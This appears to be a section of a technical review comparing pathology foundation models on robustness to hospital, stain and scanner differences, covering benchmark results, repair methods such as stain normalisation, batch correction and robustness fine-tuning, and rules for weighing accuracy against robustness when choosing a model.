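Programs that search an archive for similar cases also find the nearest embeddings. With a fragile model, a pathologist who looked up an unusual tumour would probably get too many cases from her own hospital, some with a different diagnosis, and miss better matches from elsewhere.

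### Fourteen tumour types stained in many laboratories

A more encouraging picture comes from Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, who studied sarcomas, which are rare cancers of soft tissue and bone, and the tumours that resemble them. They compared six foundation models and ResNet50, an older type of image network, on 14 diagnoses. All 835 training slides had been stained at one London hospital, the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital (RNOH), and scanned on the same type of scanner, a Leica Aperio. One test used 280 more slides from this source. The other used 813 slides from the hospital's archive, most of them stained in 73 other laboratories. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses:

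| Model | Stained at RNOH | Stained mostly elsewhere | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 10 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17 |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 18 |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 36 |

Every foundation model held up much better than ResNet50. Chai and colleagues report a fall of 6 to 10% for the best models and call the results of UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN encouraging. But a fall of six points almost doubled TITAN's error rate, from 6.8% to 13.1%, and UNI-v2 made 2.6 times as many errors as before.

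The ranking doesn't match the robustness scores. CONCH-v1.5 lost 17 points despite having one of the highest median margins on Camelyon (0.19). UNI-v2 lost 10, although its closest match, UNI2-h, has a margin of only 0.04. TITAN, which builds its slide embeddings from CONCH-v1.5's tile embeddings, lost only six points. The stages after the tile model can evidently matter a great deal, although tile size may explain part of the difference, since TITAN received tiles 512 pixels wide and CONCH-v1.5 received tiles 224 pixels wide.

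Chai and colleagues call the scanner a dominant source of lost accuracy. They scanned the same glass slides, eight per diagnosis, on machines from three manufacturers and trained a separate classifier on each set of scans. They tested all the classifiers on Aperio scans. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 did noticeably worse after training on another manufacturer's scans, while TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate.

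The scanner can't explain the falls in the table, however, because both tests used only slides scanned on Aperio machines. The falls must come from differences in staining, in earlier steps such as fixation, or in the mix of cases. For example, slides that another laboratory stained and sent to a specialist hospital could well be harder to diagnose. The two experiments also rank the models differently. Virchow did well on slides from other laboratories but not on slides from other scanners, and UNI-v2 did better across scanners than its ten-point loss would suggest. A hospital that plans to replace its scanners may need a different model from one that receives slides from many laboratories.

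Adding 121 slides from the multi-laboratory collection to the training data significantly improved results for UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Google Path Foundation and ResNet50. The changes for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM were not significant.

### How both readings can follow from the data

Chai and colleagues found that TITAN's embeddings hardly separated by scanner and showed no clear grouping by laboratory. In the prostate test by Grisi and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from TITAN's embeddings every time, and TITAN's accuracy fell sharply when hospital and diagnosis were linked.

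One reason for the difference is that all the sarcoma training slides in the main experiment came from one hospital. Every tumour type therefore carried the same hospital signature, and the classifier couldn't learn to use it as a shortcut. The experiment measures how well a classifier works on unfamiliar slides, while the test with increasing V shows what it learns when some hospitals send more cancers than others. TITAN could therefore do well on the first and badly on the second. Most developers train on slides from several hospitals, so both problems apply to their tools.

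The evidence on the embeddings is also weaker than it looks, because each of the 14 diagnoses came from a single patient. Chai and colleagues cut about 30 sections from each tumour, sent them to 30 laboratories for staining, and scanned the slides on the three machines. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the slides grouped by diagnosis, and within each diagnosis UNI-v2's embeddings split again by scanner. The diagnosis groups could equally well reflect differences between patients. The experiment shows that a change of stain rarely moved a section far from other sections of the same tumour, but not whether slides from a second patient with the same diagnosis would fall in the same group.

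The tasks also differ in how similar their classes look. Many of the 14 tumour types look quite different from each other, whereas a cancerous prostate biopsy can be almost identical to a benign one except for a few glands. A given difference in stain matters more when the classes look more alike.

### Are the most accurate models also the most robust?

The two-hospital example implies that a model that relies on the hospital signature should do worse on patients from elsewhere after training on a collection with unbalanced hospitals. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this test, for a different purpose, in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*. They trained downstream models for 31 tasks on TCGA, whose hospitals differ in their patients, and tested them on separate collections that no foundation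 model in the study had used in pretraining. The tasks covered lung, colorectal, stomach and breast cancer and included mutations, tumour subtypes and the spread of disease. The study included 19 foundation models and 6,818 patients.

The table sets the results of eight of these models beside their CRoMa scores:

| Model | Mean AUC on outside cohorts | Median CRoMa on Camelyon |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.71 | 0.20 |
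| Virchow2 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| UNI | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Virchow | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Hibou-L | 0.67 | −0.44 |
| Phikon | 0.65 | −0.20 |

The two most accurate models are also the two most robust, and the least accurate one has a clearly negative margin. The rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is about 0.73, but with eight models its confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.95. In the middle of the table, the robustness scores are little help in predicting accuracy. Virchow and Hibou-L have the same AUC although their margins are 0.60 apart, and Prov-GigaPath ranks third in accuracy with a margin close to zero.

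The correlation also doesn't prove that robustness caused the better results. CONCH was trained with captions and Virchow2 on an unusually wide range of tissues, and either could improve both accuracy and robustness without one causing the other. Neidlinger and colleagues found that performance generally rose with the size and diversity of the pretraining data, though most of these correlations weren't statistically significant.

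Choosing by average AUC has other drawbacks. A new hospital's stain, like a new scanner, can shift every score and cause false alarms without changing the AUC within that hospital. The average also hides differences between tasks. CONCH was significantly better than Virchow2 on five of the 29 two-class tasks and significantly worse on six. On tasks where few patients had the feature being predicted, such as *BRAF* mutations in colorectal cancer, Prov-GigaPath had the highest mean AUC (0.74). *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection* describes an earlier benchmark by Campanella and colleagues, covering eight foundation models, nine disease-detection tasks and 11 biomarkers, in which results also varied by task and did not depend significantly on model size.

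Neidlinger and colleagues also found a potential confounder in heat maps of the image areas behind each prediction: UNI, Hibou, Virchow and Kaiko sometimes focused on pen marks on the glass. In samples of 50 slides per cohort, 90% of slides from a German colorectal cancer study and 22% from Bern had pen marks. The marks were equally common in the different classes, so they didn't distort the overall results. If a laboratory marked only its malignant slides, however, a model could learn to use pen marks as a sign of malignancy, and no score based on hospitals would detect this.

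Some failures on outside slides have little to do with hospital signatures. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) trained image classifiers to withstand changes of stain. They tested them on five simulated hospitals, made by recolouring images from one public collection, and their own method reached an AUC of 0.906. On 150 patients from other institutions, every method they tried did no better than guessing. They attribute this to a difference in scale, since each outside image covered a larger or smaller area of tissue than the training images did. They warn against using results on simulated stain changes to estimate how a tool will perform in use.

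### From wrong answers to harmed patients

All these studies are retrospective. They use stored slides with known diagnoses and count the tiles or slides that a model gets wrong, but none tracks what happened to the patients. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) argues that the effect of such errors on patients is often poorly understood, which leaves reports of a tool's safety incomplete.

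In the sarcoma results, the models did worst on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, which are both benign. Confusing one with the other might change little for the patient, but mistaking nodular fasciitis for a sarcoma could lead to unnecessary major surgery. Accuracy counts both errors the same. It also doesn't account for the pathologist, who may overrule the tool or be misled by it.

A PubMed search for failures in clinical use found analyses of AI devices in general, but no documented case of a patient harmed because a pathology model had detected which hospital a slide came from. The search didn't cover regulators' databases or the press, so such cases may still be on record.

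The general analyses provide little evidence about pathology. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* links AI devices to 943 adverse-event reports in the United States between 2010 and 2023. The vast majority concern two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, neither of which analyses tissue slides. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. It also cites a study in which 43 of 903 authorised AI devices had been recalled. These figures can't be converted into a rate of harm per patient, because nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on or how many errors went unreported.

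Errors caused by a hospital signature are especially unlikely to show up in such reports. If a tool misses a cancer because the slide came from hospital B, the doctor who discovers the mistake sees only a missed cancer. To see the pattern, someone has to compare the tool's errors by hospital, stain and scanner, and a report on a single patient rarely contains enough information for that.

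## Can a fragile model be repaired instead of rejected?

A developer who likes a model's accuracy but not its hospital signature can try to repair it. BIFOLD describes the kind of error a repair should prevent. One model confidently called a clearly malignant tile normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had linked to healthy tissue. A repair can change the image, the embedding, the downstream model or the foundation model:

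| What changes | Repair | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image | stain normalisation | a reference slide |
| Embedding | batch correction | a set of slides from every hospital, including each new one |
| Embedding | adversarial adapter | slides from several hospitals, labelled with hospital and diagnosis |
| Downstream model | robustness losses | slides with known diagnoses, scanned on at least two scanners |
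| Foundation model | robustness fine-tuning | usually aligned images of the same tissue from several scanners and stains, without diagnoses |

Most older repair methods assume that developers train the image network themselves, but few developers can train a foundation model. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) gives the example of UNI, whose training took more than 100,000 slides and 32 graphics processors. Most repairs therefore leave the foundation model unchanged.

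### Recolouring the image

Stain normalisation relies on the fact that haematoxylin and eosin absorb red, green and blue light in different proportions. Common programs treat the light absorbed at each pixel as a sum of the two dyes:

$$-\log_{10}\frac{I}{I_0}=h\,\mathbf{v}_H+e\,\mathbf{v}_E$$

Here $I$ is the measured light in the three colour channels, $I_0$ is the light that comes through empty glass, $h$ and $e$ are the amounts of the two dyes, and $\mathbf{v}_H$ and $\mathbf{v}_E$ are their colours on this slide. The program estimates the two colours, replaces them with those of a reference slide and recalculates the pixel. It needs no diagnoses and works on a single slide from an unknown hospital.

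The result of normalisation depends on the reference. According to *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, normalisation can over-correct slides with extreme staining or exposure, or add artefacts that damage the tissue's visible structure. Many programs also rescale $h$ and $e$ to match the reference. If a slide is dark because the tumour has dense, dark nuclei, rescaling makes it paler and removes some evidence of disease.

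Normalisation also leaves much of the hospital signature in place. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that normalisation doesn't address differences in scanners' optics, resolution or compression. This fits the TCGA results, where networks could still identify the hospital after normalisation. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, cite two further studies in which normalisation didn't remove traces of individual slides from foundation models' embeddings.

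### Correcting the embedding

Batch correction comes from genetics, where measurements from different laboratories often differ by a constant amount. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average embedding of the slide's own hospital and adds the average over all hospitals:

$$z'=z-\bar z_{\text{hospital}}+\bar z_{\text{all}}$$

Fuller versions also even out the spread. But a new hospital has to supply a set of slides before anyone can correct its first case, and the average changes if the hospital's mix of patients changes.

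A plot by Filiot and colleagues suggests that subtraction could work fairly well. They plotted H-optimus-0 embeddings of the same colorectal cancer tiles from several scanners. Each scanner's tiles formed a cloud of similar shape in a different place, as if the scanner had shifted them all together. But the team doubts that correcting the finished embedding can remove the whole shift, because the fine-tuned H-optimus-0 was already much less sensitive to the scanner in its intermediate layers. They don't report how well a batch-corrected H-optimus-0 would have done on the same test, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much fine-tuning adds.

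PathoROB's team tested several repairs that leave the foundation model unchanged, including batch correction. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* concludes that such repairs and the choice of a more robust model "considerably reduced (but did not yet eliminate)" the risk of serious diagnostic errors. BIFOLD also gives a single conclusion for all the techniques, which doesn't show whether recolouring the images or correcting the embeddings works better.

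An adversarial adapter learns the correction instead. Mengliang Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, places a small trainable network, the adapter, after the frozen foundation model. One classifier tries to predict the diagnosis from the adapter's output, and another tries to predict the hospital. Training pursues

$$\min_{\text{adapter, diagnosis}}\ \max_{\text{hospital}}\ \big(L_{\text{diagnosis}}-\lambda L_{\text{hospital}}\big)$$

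where each $L$ is a classifier's error and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the hospital counts. The hospital classifier tries to reduce its own error while the adapter tries to increase it. A "gradient reversal layer" does this by flipping the sign of the hospital classifier's corrections before they reach the adapter.

Zhang reports that the hospital became much harder to predict from the adapted embeddings, while disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on data from outside the training set. An adapter may stop the classifier it was trained against from identifying the hospital and still leave information that another classifier can use. A tester should therefore train a new hospital classifier on the adapted embeddings.

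### When hospital and diagnosis coincide

Both corrections can remove information about the disease along with information about the hospital. Suppose again that 90% of slides at hospital A and 10% at hospital B show cancer, and that one number in the embedding reflects only the tissue. This number averages 1 for cancer slides and 0 for benign slides at both hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies about 95% of slides correctly.

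The number's overall average is 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, purely because A has more cancer. Batch correction mistakes this difference for a hospital effect and subtracts it. (The table leaves out the constant that the formula adds back to every slide.)

| Slides | Average before | Average after | Correct after, with the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers from A | 1 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 100 benign slides from A | 0 | −0.9 | 99.9% |
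| 100 cancers from B | 1 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 900 benign slides from B | 0 | −0.1 | 63% |

The correction lowers accuracy from 95% to 67%, even though the number being corrected had no hospital signature. If hospital A had supplied only cancers and hospital B only benign slides, the correction would have made all the averages 0 and removed the signal.

An adapter that removed every trace of the hospital would do worse still. Any classifier using its output would have to flag the same share of slides, $f$, at both hospitals, so it would be wrong on at least $|0.9-f|$ of A's slides and $|f-0.1|$ of B's. For any $f$ between 0.1 and 0.9 these add up to 0.8, so the average error is at least 40% and accuracy on these slides can't exceed 60%. In practice, the diagnosis term in the objective stops the adapter from going that far, so some of the hospital signature remains.

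A developer can limit the damage by estimating the hospital effect within each diagnosis, comparing hospital A's cancers only with hospital B's. This requires some slides of every diagnosis from every hospital. Without them, no calculation on the slides alone can separate the hospital's effect from the disease's. PathoROB's tiles don't reveal this danger because each hospital contributes equally to every class.

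### Training on two scans of the same slide

Scanning one slide on two machines avoids this problem. Both scans show the same tissue with the same diagnosis, so a developer can train a model to ignore the differences between them without guessing which ones are due to disease. Henriksen and colleagues, led from Oslo University Hospital, did this with eight frozen foundation models and 27,042 whole-slide images from 6,155 patients with colorectal cancer.

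They aligned scans of each training slide from an Aperio and a NanoZoomer scanner and cut matching tiles from both. The downstream model used attention-based pooling and trained on the sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda L_{\text{embedding}}+\lambda L_{\text{score}}$$

The score loss is the squared difference between the model's outputs for the two scans. The embedding loss compares each tile, after the first layers of the downstream model, with the same spot on the other scan and with five tiles from another patient on the same scanner:

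$$L_{\text{embedding}}=-\ln\frac{e^{s^+/0.1}}{e^{s^+/0.1}+\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{s^-_j/0.1}}$$

where $s^+$ is the cosine similarity to the matching spot and $s^-_j$ the similarity to another patient's tile. If the matching spot has a similarity of 0.6 and the five other tiles 0.8, the scanner outweighs the tissue and the loss is 3.6. With 0.9 for the matching spot and 0.3 for the others, the loss is 0.01.

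After training, the model needs only one scan per patient. An earlier method by Carloni and colleagues compared only tile embeddings. The Oslo team added the score loss because the later layers can amplify a small difference that remains between the embeddings if it helps the model classify its training slides.

The main task was to predict good or poor survival after surgery for early-stage colorectal cancer. The team trained on 1,138 patients, chose the settings on 1,112 others and tested on nearly 2,900 patients from the SCOT trial. Most of the test patients had one tumour section scanned on five scanners, three of which had supplied no training images. The team also tested on other sections that UK laboratories had cut from the same tumours, stained and scanned.

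The embeddings strongly reflected which scanner was used. A linear classifier trained on one trial's tiles identified the scanner for 98.6 to 100% of the other trial's tiles, depending on the foundation model. Ordinary downstream models were sensitive to these scanner differences. When Henriksen and colleagues compared images of the same patient from different scanners, the predictions of good or poor survival agreed in about 80% of cases for Hibou-L, 86% for Phikon-v2 and 90 to 93% for the other six. At 90% agreement, changing the scanner would move about 100 of every 1,000 patients into the other group. Training with the added losses raised agreement above 95% for every model except Hibou-L and Phikon-v2.

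The paper's supplementary tables give mostly lower figures for survival, without explaining the difference, but they cover every model and both tasks:

| Model | Survival: agreement without → with added losses | Chosen $\lambda$ | Lymph nodes: agreement without → with added losses | Chosen $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 91.0% → 95.2% | 150 | 80.0% → 97.1% | 150 |
| H-optimus-1 | 91.0% → 94.5% | 30 | 84.8% → 96.1% | 75 |
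| H-optimus-0 | 90.3% → 93.8% | 20 | 84.9% → 94.9% | 75 |
| UNI2-h | 90.0% → 93.4% | 100 | 84.2% → 96.0% | 125 |
| UNI | 85.7% → 93.9% | 40 | 75.2% → 91.9% | 100 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 85.1% → 95.3% | 125 | 85.7% → 92.7% | 40 |
| Phikon-v2 | 82.0% → 90.7% | 40 | 80.0% → 92.6% | 25 |
| Hibou-L | 74.9% → 92.0% | 25 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 7.5 |

Ordinary training also tended to produce very high or very low scores, which a doctor could easily take for confidence. It was not uncommon for two scans of the same patient to get opposite extreme scores, one for a good outcome and the other for a poor one. The added losses made the scores less extreme.

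### Where more robustness costs accuracy

The second task was to predict whether an early (stage T1) colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors can often remove such a cancer without major surgery, but may operate on the bowel afterwards if they suspect spread. The added losses improved accuracy for all eight models. Virchow2 improved most, from an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.73. In survival prediction, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that the losses steer the model towards biological information, which also helps on new patients.

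The lymph node result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test compares 20 training runs with 20 others on the same 290 Dutch patients, so it rules out a lucky random seed but doesn't account for the small number of patients. An AUC of 0.73 in this group has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.79. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of patients for tuning on this task. If the team chose $\lambda$ using the test patients, the gains are somewhat overstated.

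For each foundation model, they tried 28 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000. Consistency kept improving as $\lambda$ increased, but accuracy improved at first and then fell. The fall isn't surprising, because a model that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless for telling patients apart.

The team chose the $\lambda$ with the best balance between accuracy and consistency. For survival, they defined this balance as accuracy minus 0.627 times inconsistency, where inconsistency is the average standard deviation of a patient's scores across scans, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. As the table shows, the chosen values ranged from 20 to 150 for survival and from 7.5 to 150 for lymph nodes, and most models needed a different value for each task. A developer therefore can't copy a published value and needs tuning slides for each new task.

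### What the Oslo results mean for selection

In survival prediction, the least robust foundation model with the added losses gave more consistent scores than the most robust one without them. Average inconsistency was around 0.25 for the better models without the losses and below 0.2 for every model with them. The advantage almost disappears when a threshold splits the scores into two groups. In the supplementary figures, Phikon-v2 reached 90.7% agreement with the losses, while Virchow2 and H-optimus-1 reached 91.0% without them. Even so, a developer with paired scans has less reason to reject a fragile model outright. Without paired scans, the choice of foundation model matters more. A hospital that buys a finished product can't add the losses, but it can ask whether the vendor used them.

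Of the eight models, Hibou-L had the lowest accuracy in survival prediction and the highest in lymph node prediction. A developer who rejected it after the first task would have lost the most accurate model for the second. The models' consistency also varied between tasks. Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 are far apart on PathoROB's robustness index, yet before the repair both reached only 80.0% agreement on lymph nodes. After the repair, Virchow2 was the most consistent of all the models. The repair didn't make the models equal, so starting with a good one may still help.

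Both tasks concern colorectal cancer, and all the downstream models used the same kind of pooling. For the survival task, the team chose its settings using patients scanned on the same five scanners as the test patients, so none of the scanners was entirely new at testing. Scanning every training slide twice is also expensive. Henriksen and colleagues expect that an artificially altered copy could replace the second scan, though probably with less benefit. Several authors own shares in DoMore Diagnostics, which develops AI tests for cancer, and two work there, including Henriksen, who developed the method.

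### Fine-tuning the foundation model

Robustness losses have to be part of every new downstream model. Fine-tuning instead changes the foundation model's own weights, so that every tool built on it can benefit. In July 2026 Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, reported results for ten models. SPECTRA, a similar method from Sophont, the company behind OpenMidnight, covers seven. The table gives the average robustness index on three PathoROB datasets:

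| Model | Original | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Waiv's method raised Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon from 0.02 to 0.70, and the model's tiles now group by tumour and normal tissue instead of by hospital. None of the Camelyon hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. But the method doesn't repair every model. Phikon reached only 0.24 on the same dataset.

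Filiot and colleagues say they observed no trade-off between robustness and performance, which is right on average. Across 63 slide-level tasks, the mean score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the mean correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. (The paper's headline gain of 43% makes the improvement look much larger because it is the average fall in the models' summed ranks.) Some tasks got worse. For example, UNI2-h's AUC for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 66.6% to 63.8%, and H0-mini lost about a point in tile classification. Filiot and colleagues list slight losses of this kind among the paper's limitations.

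Waiv has a commercial interest in robust models, and nobody else can fully check its results. SPECTRA's developers note that, as of September 2026, the paper had no methods section and didn't specify the training data or objective. Waiv has released two of the ten modified models, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k). Filiot also has a personal stake in some of the original models. He was the first author of the Phikon and Phikon-v2 papers and, while at Owkin, of *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, which introduced H0-mini.

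SPECTRA's method and code, by contrast, are public. Its training images come from PLISM, a collection of sections from 46 types of human tissue. The laboratory stained the sections in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, and the images are aligned so that 16,278 positions match across all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. At each training step, the program picks two combinations and 900 positions. For each tile, the model has to find the tile at the same position among the 900 from the other combination. Those 900 tiles all share one stain and one scanner, so the model can only use the tissue to identify the match. Training adjusts small add-on matrices with less than 5% as many parameters as the model, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps.

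A cheaper option for a developer without aligned images is to train a similar add-on with strongly altered images, as Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) did in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information, but say only that the result "may" be more robust.

SPECTRA also provides the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can lower accuracy. On a TCGA cancer classification task, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The model may have stopped using hospital-specific shortcuts, in which case the lower score better reflects its ability to classify cancer, or it may have lost useful biological information. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The training images could have caused such a loss. Tiles with different stains come from neighbouring tissue sections,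 which don't contain exactly the same cells, so training may teach the model to ignore small but real differences.

### Why a repaired model needs new validation

Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so a downstream model trained on the old ones is no longer suited to the new ones. The developer has to recompute any stored embeddings, retrain the downstream model and set a new threshold. Batch correction, adapters and stain normalisation also change the downstream model's inputs. After any of these repairs, the earlier validation results apply to a different product, and regulators may see it that way too.

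Fine-tuning can improve a model's average performance while making its predicted probabilities less reliable. After fine-tuning with SPECTRA, calibration worsened for four of the seven models, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h, even though their ability to separate the classes generally improved. If patients are flagged at a predicted risk of 10%, for example, a patient whose predicted risk falls from 12% to 8% after fine-tuning would no longer be flagged.

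The score that guided the repair can't serve as an independent test of it. SPECTRA's developers used the robustness index to choose which version of each model to keep, and they acknowledge that this makes the reported gains in that index too optimistic. A buyer should look for results on hospitals, scanners and tasks that weren't used in the repair.

Paired images teach a model to ignore only the differences within each pair. Two scans of one slide have the same fixation, section thickness and stain, so a model can still use those to recognise the hospital. They also show the same tumour biology, so the added losses can't correct a model that relies on signs of microsatellite instability to predict a *BRAF* mutation. Validation after a repair therefore has to include slides that other laboratories prepared from start to finish. For biomarker models, it also has to include the stratified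 tests.

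## How should accuracy and robustness be weighed against each other?

More robustness doesn't have to mean less accuracy. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, fine-tuning raised every model's robustness index by 0.05 to 0.37, while nearest-neighbour accuracy, averaged over three datasets, changed by at most half a percentage point. But most buyers choose among finished models, and the most accurate of these often isn't the most robust. Buyers could choose the model with the highest average accuracy, the highest weighted sum of accuracy and robustness, or the best performance at its worst site. They could also set a minimum for robustness and choose the most accurate model that meets it.

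### The rules applied to real models

The table shows two averages that Alber and colleagues report for seven models with public weights. The accuracy column averages several kinds of score across 23 tasks. The robustness column averages scores on Plismbench and three PathoROB datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| Midnight-12k | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| H-optimus-0 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
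| Virchow2 | 63.9 | 76.0 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| UNI | 62.0 | 54.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60.5 | 40.0 |

(Atlas 2 beats them all on both, with 67.7 and 85.7, but those are its developer's own figures. The choice is harder without it.)

A buyer choosing by average accuracy would take UNI2-h. Average accuracy is a sensible starting point, because patients need correct answers and accuracy tends to carry over to new sites. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the chest X-ray classifiers most accurate in-house were generally also the most accurate on outside data. Choosing by average accuracy fails when the lead is small or the test hospitals are unlike the buyer's. UNI2-h is 1.4 points ahead of Virchow2 here, but on another suite of 53 tasks in the same report, Virchow2 leads by 57.4 to 57.0.

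A weighted sum makes the exchange rate explicit:

$$S = wA + (1-w)R$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $R$ is robustness and $w$ is the weight on accuracy. It suits a buyer who really would accept a little less of one for a lot more of the other. The trouble is the scales. The seven models span 36 points of robustness and only about five of accuracy, so robustness dominates the raw sum, and Virchow2 wins unless accuracy gets more than 88% of the weight. If the buyer first stretches both columns to run from 0 to 1, equal weights put UNI2-h narrowly ahead, by 0.858 to 0.854. Deleting Phikon-v2, which nobody was going to buy, changes the stretching and puts Virchow2 back in front, by 0.79 to 0.76.

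A single score can also be a weighted sum without looking like one. The Perturbation Performance Index of Yajnik and colleagues averages the AUC over increasingly strong image changes. A model whose AUC falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.51 would score 0.75, as would one that stays at 0.75 throughout. A hospital with well-controlled slides would much prefer the first.

Setting a minimum for robustness treats it as a safety requirement that extra accuracy can't offset. That is appropriate when a failure would be unacceptable however well the tool did elsewhere. But the choice of minimum can change which model is chosen. The most accurate model left in the table is UNI2-h with a minimum of 65, Midnight-12k with 66, H-optimus-0 with 70 and Virchow2 with 75. The robustness studies also don't link any score to an acceptable number of missed cancers. A minimum of 0.9 on the robustness index would have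 ruled out all 20 models in the 2025 PathoROB preprint, since Ebbert and Della Corte give the highest score as 0.877. A requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity at every outside site" is easier to defend, because it describes results for patients.

The worst-site rule needs results for each site, which the averages above don't contain. In the sarcoma study, UNI-v2 was the most accurate on slides stained in-house, but TITAN was the most accurate on slides from elsewhere, so the worst-site rule would select TITAN. The rule protects a hospital that doesn't know which test site it will resemble, but it can let one unusual site determine the choice. Suppose model C finds 90% of cancers at each of ten sites, while model D finds 96% at nine of them and 89% at the tenth (invented figures). With 200 cancers per site, C would miss 200 in total and D would miss 94, but the rule would still select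 C.

### Two models and 2,000 cancers

None of these rules accounts for how likely the bad case is. To see why that matters, suppose a hospital network sees 2,000 cancers a year and is choosing between two models with equal specificity at every site. Model A has 97% sensitivity in validation and 82% at its worst outside site. Model B has 95% and 93%.

| | Cancers missed if local slides resemble the validation slides | Cancers missed if they resemble the worst site |
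|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 360 |
| Model B | 100 | 140 |

Average accuracy in validation favours A and the worst-site rule favours B. Let $p$ be the chance that the network's slides resemble those of the worst site. The expected numbers of missed cancers are then

$$\text{A: } 60(1-p)+360p = 60+300p \qquad \text{B: } 100(1-p)+140p = 100+40p$$

A is the better choice if $60+300p < 100+40p$, which means $p < 40/260$, or about 15%. A misses 40 fewer cancers than B in the good case and 220 more in the bad case, so the good case has to be more than five times as likely as the bad one.

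We can also treat $p$ as a share of the slides instead of a probability. If both models perform on a fifth of the network's cancers as they do at the worst site, A misses 120 cancers a year and B misses 108.

A real hospital may fall somewhere between the two columns. If each model's sensitivity moves the same fraction of the way from its left-column value to its right-column value, the two models are equal when each finds 94.7% of cancers. A therefore loses its advantage once its sensitivity falls just 2.3 points from 97%. The example also treats every missed cancer as equally bad and leaves out the pathologist, who may catch some of them.

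### How a local test changes the odds

Suppose the network puts $p$ at 30% before testing anything. B is then clearly better, with 112 expected misses against 150. Now the network runs A on 50 of its own slides with known cancers. A miss is six times as likely if the slides resemble the worst site (18% against 3%), and a correct answer is slightly less likely (82% against 97%). With $k$ misses, Bayes' rule gives

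$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\left(\frac{0.18}{0.03}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.82}{0.97}\right)^{50-k}$$

| Misses among 50 cancers | Chance that local slides resemble the worst site | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | A |
| 3 | 3% | A |
| 4 | 20% | B |
| 5 | 63% | B |

If the network follows this table, its expected number of missed cancers drops from 112 to about 87 a year. That is a large improvement from 50 slides, but a single slide can change the decision, and so can the starting guess. A network that started at 10% would be at only 6% after four misses and would still choose A. Running both models on the same local slides compares them more directly, and using more slides makes the starting guess matter less.

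### Why the winner's score is too high

A's 97% may overstate its accuracy. When a buyer tests many models and picks the one with the highest score, that score is usually partly luck. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with programs that guess coin flips. A single guesser has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right, but among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 18%.

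Suppose 20 pathology models all have a true accuracy of 95% and a buyer tests each on 500 slides. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about

$$0.95+1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{500}}\approx 0.968$$

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. (An exact calculation gives 96.7%.) On new slides the winner should drop back to 95%, even if the new slides come from the same hospital and scanner. Someone could easily mistake that drop for a lack of robustness.

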